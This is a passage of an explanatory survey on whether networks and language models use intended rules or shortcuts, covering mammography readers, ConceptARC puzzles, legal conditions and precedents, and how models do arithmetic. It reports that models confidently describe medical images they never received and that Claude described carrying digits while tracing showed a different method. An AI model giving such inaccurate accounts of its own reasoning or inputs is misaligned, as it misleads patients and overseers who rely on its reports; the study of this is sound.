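In one of the more careful comparisons of experts and networks, Makino and colleagues at New York University gave the same 720 breast screening exams to ten radiologists and five networks, after blurring the images by different amounts. Blurring removes fine detail, so readers who rely on it should do worse. The networks judged every exam at all nine levels of blur, including none. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing judgments.

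They analysed two kinds of lesion separately. One kind was microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks. Blurring them made both radiologists and networks worse at telling cancers from other cases. The radiologists got steadily worse under mild blurring and then levelled off, whereas the networks performed about as well under mild blurring and got worse as it became severe.

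The difference was much larger for soft tissue lesions, such as masses, where blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks clearly worse. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur.

The networks also used different parts of the image than radiologists did. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious areas on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only outside the marked areas lowered the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks seem to have relied on detail scattered over areas that the radiologists did not consider suspicious.

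Makino and colleagues call this detail spurious because radiologists manage without it. They also found that networks trained on blurred images could separate soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks could on sharp images. Both findings show that the networks didn't need the detail, but an unnecessary cue can still be a genuine sign of cancer. The researchers guess that the networks relied on the borders of lesions while radiologists looked more at the bright interiors. Borders are a real part of a lesion, but dense breast tissue often hides them, so a network that depends on them could fail for some patients. The evidence on this point is thin, because the exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

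### Right answers from unintended rules

Many newer systems are language models that also accept images, so researchers can ask them which rule they followed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles centre on simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

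The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and could run code. In this setup, o3 got 76% of the puzzles right, slightly more than the 73% people got right in an earlier study.

The researchers then read the rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle, but Claude's rule was to find the least common digits and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the correct answer. Among correct answers, about 27% of the rules from o3 and Gemini were unintended or wrong, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

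The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and they had no human rules for wrong answers. A model may also state a rule other than the one it used. The answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could also produce a matching rule for an answer it reached some other way.

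Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. Given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but got only 29% of the answers right, because it often worked out the rule and then failed to draw the grid.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". This leaves the puzzles unchanged but removes any help from numerical order. Accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a harder set that inspired ConceptARC, and from 22–23% to 13–17% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of numerical shortcuts, but in either case the model depended on something irrelevant to the puzzles.

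Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in *ConceptARC at Scale* with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. This could mean that it had found only part of the rule, or that it knew the rule but made mistakes applying it. They also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles. It fully solved 2% of them after training on three examples of each, and 58% after training on 24. A partial rule or shortcut that happens to fit three examples is less likely to fit 24, so this is what we would expect if the network had been learning partial rules or shortcuts.

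The same study also gives evidence that the models learn abstract ideas. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to have similar activations in Qwen. A puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. However, they did not change the activations to test whether the model uses this similarity to solve puzzles.

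The strongest current systems score much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this year's competition. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it using standard software that lets a model keep notes as it goes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. These systems can clearly solve the puzzles, but the scores don't measure how often they use the intended rules, and Beger and colleagues have not repeated their analysis of rules with them.

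### Answers about missing images

Leaving out an image is a simple way to test whether a model uses it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray", with no X-ray attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from non-existent images, its answers often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. A model's description of an image it never received can't be a faithful explanation of its answer, however plausible it sounds.

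Four leading models also kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were removed from six standard tests. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that scores 60% on a test with five options would keep a third of its score by answering at random. But the questions also contain clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They don't claim that models never use images, and their results reveal problems with the tests as much as with the models.

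Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried to avoid this problem by using 175 medical-journal questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% expected by chance. It seems to have used clues in the answer options, because its text-only accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones. The older GPT-4o scored only 3% without images because it usually declined to answer, which was the better response.

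Swapping the image is more informative than removing it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they take as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But the text had not changed, so a model that ignored images would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all of them wrong. GPT-5 evidently followed the new image about half the time.

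In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in smaller models that anyone can download. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. Of the five models that received both image and question, three clearly used the image. These three changed 48–54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, and 22–26% when it did not. A fourth changed its answers about equally often in both cases. The fifth, a medical model called LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question.

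Ordinary accuracy would not reliably reveal such behaviour. In one group of questions, the patient always had the condition asked about, and a model that received no images scored 92% by nearly always answering yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Text can also override an image that is present. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of every model in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to 17–34%, which is below chance. Replacing the image made little difference to most of them. By contrast, *OpenMedReason* (2026) describes a test designed to need the image, on which blank images lowered the accuracy of all five models by roughly 25%. Another model also rated the quality of their written reasoning 30–51% lower.

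In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), extra training reduced how often models treated a blank or wrong image as if it supported the question, from 45–88% of cases to 3–18%. The remaining errors were least common with blank images and most common when the wrong image was of the same general kind as the right one.

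## Can a network decide legal cases correctly without learning the law?

Law is a good place to compare networks with people because lawyers and judges have to state their reasons. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, they argue from precedents, past decisions that bind or guide later ones. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) contrasts law with speech recognition, where a correct answer needs no further justification. Legal decisions must also rest on sound reasons, so a shortcut is a fault even when it leads to the right verdict.

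### Factors and distinctions

Two early computer programs, HYPO and CATO, modelled how lawyers argue from precedents in trade secret disputes. Both compared cases by factors, which are typical patterns of fact that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists CATO's 26 factors. For example, one favours the plaintiff if the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and another favours the defendant if competitors already knew the secret.

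Suppose a company sues a rival for using its secret. The company was the only maker of the product, which helps its case, but it revealed the information to the rival during negotiations, which hurts it. In a precedent with both factors, the company that sued won. The rival's lawyer can argue that the precedent is a poor guide because the cases differ in two ways. The company in the precedent had taken security measures, while this one took none that we know of, and in this case anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart.

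Such differences are called distinctions. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a distinction as a factor that helped the precedent's winner but is missing from the new case, or one that favours the precedent's loser and is present only in the new case. A distinction is significant if the other side can't play it down. For example, if the company had made outsiders promise confidentiality, it could play down the difference by arguing that this also showed an effort to protect the secret. Arguing this way requires understanding why each fact matters, as well as recognising which cases look alike.

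### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a network that decides cases correctly has also learned an acceptable rationale, meaning the conditions that would justify its decisions. With real law this can be hard to judge, so Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

1. They have reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
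2. They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each applicant was a list of 64 values, 12 of which mattered for eligibility, while the other 52 were noise. Half of the 2,400 applicants in the training data were eligible. The ineligible half fell into six equal groups. Each group was designed to fail a different condition, and its members' remaining details were chosen at random. Three networks of different depths correctly classified 98.75–99.25% of 2,000 new applicants.

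The networks had nevertheless missed two of the conditions. When Bench-Capon varied the age of applicants who met every other condition, two of the networks approved people of any age. The third made some use of age, but its threshold was far too low. All three ignored the distance condition.

Arithmetic shows how the networks could still score so well. Suppose there are 1,200 ineligible applicants, with 200 designed to fail each of six conditions, and each applicant also has an even chance of failing any other condition. A network that checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse will reject the 200 designed to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000, or 700 in all. If it checks two conditions, it will reject 400 plus three quarters of the other 800, or 1,000 in all. With four conditions, it will reject 1,175. It will also approve all 1,200 eligible applicants, so it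 will get only 25 of 2,400 wrong, an accuracy of about 98.95%, without using age or distance.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added a much larger training set. They also built dedicated test sets, in which applicants meet every condition except possibly the one being tested. The table shows the average accuracy of their simplest network over 50 runs.

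| Training data | Ordinary test | Ineligible applicants fail only one condition | Age condition alone | Distance condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants, may fail several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 applicants, may fail several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 applicants, fail only one condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 applicants, fail only one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

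A network that approved everyone would also score 50% on distance. The 72% suggests that the network had learned even less of the law than Bench-Capon's arithmetic implies. If it had mastered four conditions and assumed the other two were met, it would have approved all the eligible applicants and rejected two-thirds of the rest, scoring 83%.

The network improved only a little with more data of the same kind, but a great deal when trained on applicants who fail just one condition. When Bench-Capon first tried this, the network learned that the pension age differs by five years between women and men, but put it at 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65. In the replication with 50,000 applicants, the network learned the correct ages.

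Someone has to know the conditions to create the data for this repair. Real applicants might supply such data anyway, since people with no chance of qualifying are less likely to apply. But Bench-Capon warned against relying on this, because someone who doesn't know the conditions can't tell which kind of data they have.

When Steging and colleagues reduced the law to the age and distance conditions and removed the noise, their networks scored about 98% or better on every test, so the earlier results don't show that networks are unable to learn such rules. In the full version, the ordinary training data did little to make the networks learn the two conditions, because ignoring both lowered accuracy only slightly.

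### A missing condition in Dutch law

The same thing happened with a real law. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, someone who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage if five conditions hold. One is imputability, meaning the act is attributable to the person through fault, the law or common opinion. Steging and colleagues described each case with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases.

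Networks trained on all of these got all or nearly all answers right. Others, trained on samples of 500 cases, scored 98–99% on an ordinary test and 91–94% on a dedicated test of imputability. Always answering "must repair" would have scored 87.5% on the dedicated test. The deepest network largely ignored imputability. When the act was not imputable, its average output was 0.875, where 0 would have been correct and 1 means "must repair".

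The likely reason is again the training data. Only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases fail on imputability alone, so a balanced sample of 500 should contain about four.

Steging and colleagues propose a general method, similar to the way programmers test one part of a program at a time. Evaluators first check that the system is accurate overall, then run it on tests that experts have designed, one for each important condition. The method works on any system because it needs only inputs and outputs, but it can find only the gaps that experts think to look for.

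### What SHAP and LIME missed

Feature attribution might offer an easier way to find a missing condition, since it should give age a low score if the network ignores age. Two of the most common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an input and records how the network's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near that input, and the weights serve as the explanation.

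SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose the output is 0.2 when neither age nor marital status is known, 0.4 with age alone, 0.5 with marital status alone and 0.9 with both. Age adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. Marital status adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

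In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both methods to the benefit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary applicants, SHAP gave distance about the same score as the noise, and neither sex nor type of patient was among the top 20 features, so anyone who knew the law would have seen that something was wrong.

For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary applicants, SHAP gave high scores to distance and type of patient. Only sex scored low, which is reasonable because it matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. The network's rationale looked sound, but it scored just 60% and 64% on the two dedicated tests. It had learned that distance matters but not how. A single score for distance can't show whether a network approves in-patients' spouses who live within 50 miles or within 80. Steging and colleagues also checked LIME on a smaller number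 of cases, and its results agreed with SHAP's. Both methods can reveal that a network ignores a condition, but plausible scores don't establish that it applies the condition correctly.

### Which past cases count

The benefit networks had conditions to follow but no precedents. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) looked for the use of precedent by networks that read the facts of a case and predict how the European Court of Human Rights will rule. They used influence functions, the shortcut that Koh and Liang adapted, to estimate how much each of about 8,000 training cases affected each prediction, then compared these estimates with the precedents the judges had used.

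The match was poor, with a highest correlation of 0.18, and the networks that predicted best were not the ones closest to the judges. The networks matched the judges somewhat better on precedents that had the same outcome as the new case. For most other kinds of precedent, including many that judges cite to distinguish them from the new case, the correlation was negligible or negative.

A judge's citations are an incomplete record of what the judge considered, so we should expect some mismatch. A more direct test is to change the past cases a model is shown. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. These are not court cases, but deciding them also involves written rules, a new case and a record of old ones.

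One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covered advertised amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences, so the request was borderline. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, approved it in three of six attempts.

The researchers then added three past cases that were near-copies of the request but deserved to be denied. In one of them, the only fault was a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek never approved the guest's request when these cases were recorded as "deny", but approved it all six times when they were recorded as "approve".

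Across 65 close calls under nine policies, changing only the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect nearly vanished when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. DeepSeek was therefore doing something like case-based reasoning, reusing the outcomes of cases that closely resembled the new one.

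Following past decisions can be reasonable. If a company has refunded someone for a crooked shower head, an employee might conclude that the company applies its policy generously. But the researchers told the model to apply the written criteria. The effect was still 21.8 points when they also warned it that past decisions might be wrong and that the criteria determine the outcome.

### Facts that push the other way

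Yao and colleagues also removed the recorded decisions and varied only the facts. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request six times out of six when it appeared alongside the three weak claims. When it appeared alongside three strong claims, such as one about a winter stay with no hot water at all, DeepSeek never approved the request and called the guest's problem a minor inconvenience.

The table gives results for all seven models in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for the original near-copies, and the second is for another set that differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call.

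| Model | Recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Facts changed from weak to strong claims, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39, +52 | −24, −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28, +31 | −22, −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11, +23 | −27, −31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4, −4 | −19, −41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23, +36 | −20, −30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4, +2 | −13, −25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3, −8 | −27, −41 |

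The researchers detected no positive effect of recorded decisions in Opus or Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models in the study, or in Terra. Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions with the second set. But an average near zero can hide effects in both directions. With the second set, the "approve" decisions made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

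The facts affected all six Claude and GPT models, lowering approval by 13 to 41 points when the past cases were strong claims. Yao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may use the strong claims to work out what the new request lacks, even if the rules don't require it. Or the strong claims may lead the model to apply a higher standard, as an average essay seems worse after several excellent ones. The effect was about the same size for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

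Either way, the comparison seems to have made Sol's answers worse. They matched the annotators' on 94.9% of requests when Sol was given no past cases, and less often whenever it was given cases without decisions. Lawyers distinguish a precedent so that they don't have to follow its outcome, but that reason didn't apply here because the cases came without outcomes.

The design probably exaggerates how much past cases matter in ordinary use. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, and for 35 of the 40 requests that people annotated, the policy did not directly decide the answer. They also wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant. When a keyword search picked the cases from a store, reversing every stored decision still shifted DeepSeek's answers by 24.9 points, but the store held the same invented cases.

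### Legal concepts in language models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether six models could argue from precedents when given the relevant factors. The models compared pairs of invented trade-secret cases with four factors each, and all six found the distinctions every time. They then had to judge whether a given distinction could be emphasised or played down, using a diagram of how factors support broader legal concerns. The five models that reason in writing before answering scored 65–92% on this task, with GPT-5 the best. These five scored only 11–34% when they had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair of cases.

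The third task is hard partly because it combines many small judgments, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. In one example, a model overlooked a single link in the diagram and wrongly called a distinction significant. Written reasoning helped a great deal. A version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing scored 79% on the second task and 34% on the third, while a version that answers directly scored 30% and zero. These models date from 2025, so current models may score higher.

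Zhang and Ashley had three small open models read thousands of short invented passages, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activations whether a given legal factor was present. It worked almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models. However, a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did about as well, so the activations may reflect the wording and not the legal idea. In one model, the same single signal was the best indicator of two legally distinct factors, "the secret could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". The researchers did not change the activations to see whether the models use this information when they decide anything.

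### Naming the law and applying it

Current models are good at producing what looks like legal reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European cases about freedom of expression. The court applies a four-step test to such cases: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Law students found these steps in the model's answers 96–100% of the time, even when the prompt did not describe them.

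GPT-5.4's verdicts were less impressive. It got 17 or 18 of 22 cases right, depending on the prompt, and always answering "violation" would have got 17. The students' ratings of how thoroughly it reasoned barely correlated with whether it was right (0.08), though this is weak evidence on its own because there were few cases and most of the ratings were high.

In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts sent to a prisoner, and the court accepted this partly because staff could not reasonably check large quantities of loose paper for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analysis left out this practical reason. It also suggested that the interference was probably unlawful, but went on to the next step without stating what followed from that.

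Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, directly tested whether the law a model names affects its verdict. They kept the facts the same and changed which law they asked the model about. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, they may violate the right to private life, but this has no obvious connection with the ban on torture. A model that applies the law should therefore give different verdicts when asked about each.

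The seven open models named the correct legal authority in 67–100% of their answers, as instructed. But when the researchers swapped the two rights being tested, six models changed their verdicts in only 31–59% of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were legitimate, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. A fairer test used confidentiality agreements where the two obligations had different correct answers, so a model applying them correctly would always change its verdict. The models did so in 50–67% of these cases. This test had only 12 cases per model, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

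In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", which changed the answer at most 22% of the time. This result is less informative, because the surrounding text may have contained everything needed to decide, and a good lawyer might not have needed the name either.

### A model that followed precedent when judges did not

One comparison with real judges partly favoured a model. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy had no legal relevance, but it affected the judges' decisions, while precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o was affected by precedent but not clearly by sympathy. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic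 defendant, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges.

GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage. It could not take in the full documents, so it worked from its own summaries of the longest ones, which may have left out some of the subtle signs of sympathy. Among newer models that read everything, Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both. The 25 runs also came from one model, so they are weak evidence of how much AI judges would differ from one another.

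Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, because its decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and they doubt that students judge better than professionals. They also argue that departing from a rule can be wise when following it would produce a bad result. The judges may have had this in mind, but none of their written reasons mentioned sympathy, and most cited precedent.

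## How do networks do arithmetic, and how do they say they do it?

The schoolbook method of addition is fixed: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. Lawyers, by contrast, can disagree about the right way to reason through a case. Researchers can also trace much of what a network does in place of the schoolbook method, so they can check whether a language model describes its own method correctly.

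### Adding angles

The best-understood example is modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do the same with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

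The network converts the numbers to angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30° further round, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. It then combines them using two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

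In the example, the cosine of the total is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer, 1, scores 1, while its neighbours 12 and 2 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. To widen the gap, the network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a second clock, where each hour moves the hand 150°, the right answer again scores 1, but 12 and 2 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer and no more than 1 for any other. The network with 113 numbers used five circles.

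Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used these circles by altering it, a more demanding test than most explanations of networks have passed. In one layer, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with values from simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single circle, and accuracy did not change. The network's error clearly increased when they removed any one of the five circles from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five circles.

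The network first memorised the training pairs, getting them all right while failing on new ones. The circle method then developed gradually, and the network started to get new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Its answers to the training pairs stayed correct throughout, so nobody could tell from them that it was switching from remembered cases to a general method.

Other kinds of network can learn this method too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network uses trigonometric identities in the same way to do modular addition with pictures.

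### A different method with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two versions of a small transformer on addition modulo 59. The standard version learned to add angles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. In the other version, they held attention constant, which controls how much information a transformer takes from each part of its input. This version learned a method they call the Pizza algorithm.

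The Pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but it finds the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195°, on the other side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, or one o'clock, the correct answer for both pairs.

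This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar errors. The network compensates by using several circles. When the researchers removed all but one, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

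Both networks represent numbers on circles, and their accuracy would not show that they use the circles differently. Zhong and colleagues told them apart partly by how strongly each network favoured the right answer. In the Pizza network, that strength depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. When they isolated this network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Finding that a network represents numbers on a circle therefore does not show how it adds them.

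*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different methods networks learn for modular addition are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use "the same method" can therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Networks trained only on sums can't describe their method, but a user can ask a language model how it got an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

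The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to one output. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between parts of a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each point. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active at each point on average. They labelled features by looking at what makes them active, and for addition they could check all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. A program removed the less influential parts, and the researchers grouped similar features by hand.

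For 36 + 59, the graph showed two kinds of path running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by linking features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for totals near 92. The other works out the last digit by linking features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for totals ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

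The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, but the model also uses it in tasks that aren't written as sums. For example, it is active when the model predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the feature for "near 92" stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. But a model that carried could also have answered 98, because 39 + 59 is 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same logic the answer should have been 92. The independence of the two paths is better evidence that the model doesn't use the schoolbook method, in which the tens digit depends on the result of adding the ones. The last-digit path and the estimate of size each survived when the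 researchers suppressed the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. The researchers also traced the answer it gave in that conversation and found the same features active, so it had not switched to the standard method. Its explanation was right that it combined the 6 and the 9, but wrong about how it got the tens digit.

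Attribution graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter next to 1945 but did not show how Claude had identified 1945 as correct.

The replacement network also imitates the original imperfectly. In a smaller model, the two networks agreed on the most likely next word only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy words. Each graph therefore includes correction terms that make its output match the model's, but nobody knows what computation these terms represent. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The case for Claude's two paths rests on the interventions and on studies of other models that found similar results using different methods.

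### Rules of thumb or trigonometry?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. They studied four models, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. To find which parts matter, they gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer shifted. About 1.5% of the units in each middle and later MLP layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

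Many of these units follow simple rules. One is active in subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such units each add a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

The researchers matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. Turning off all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer in the problems it got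 wrong.

These interventions show that the units matter, but the labels are less certain. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people could recognise, and counted a unit as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that the model may use different categories.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J and Pythia, two of the same models, along with a newer Llama, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that all three represent a number as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. This takes nine values, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each of the four circles.

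The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing the activations for that number with the helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with the model's actual activations for the right number, and with a standard nine-value summary of those activations that does not assume any circles.

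| Problem | Actual activations | Helix | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder when dividing a by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activations, and removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the standard summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

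By the end of the computation, the activations fitted a helix for the total, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm. But the Pizza algorithm also ends with the total as a position on a circle, so we can't tell from this result alone which of the two a model used.

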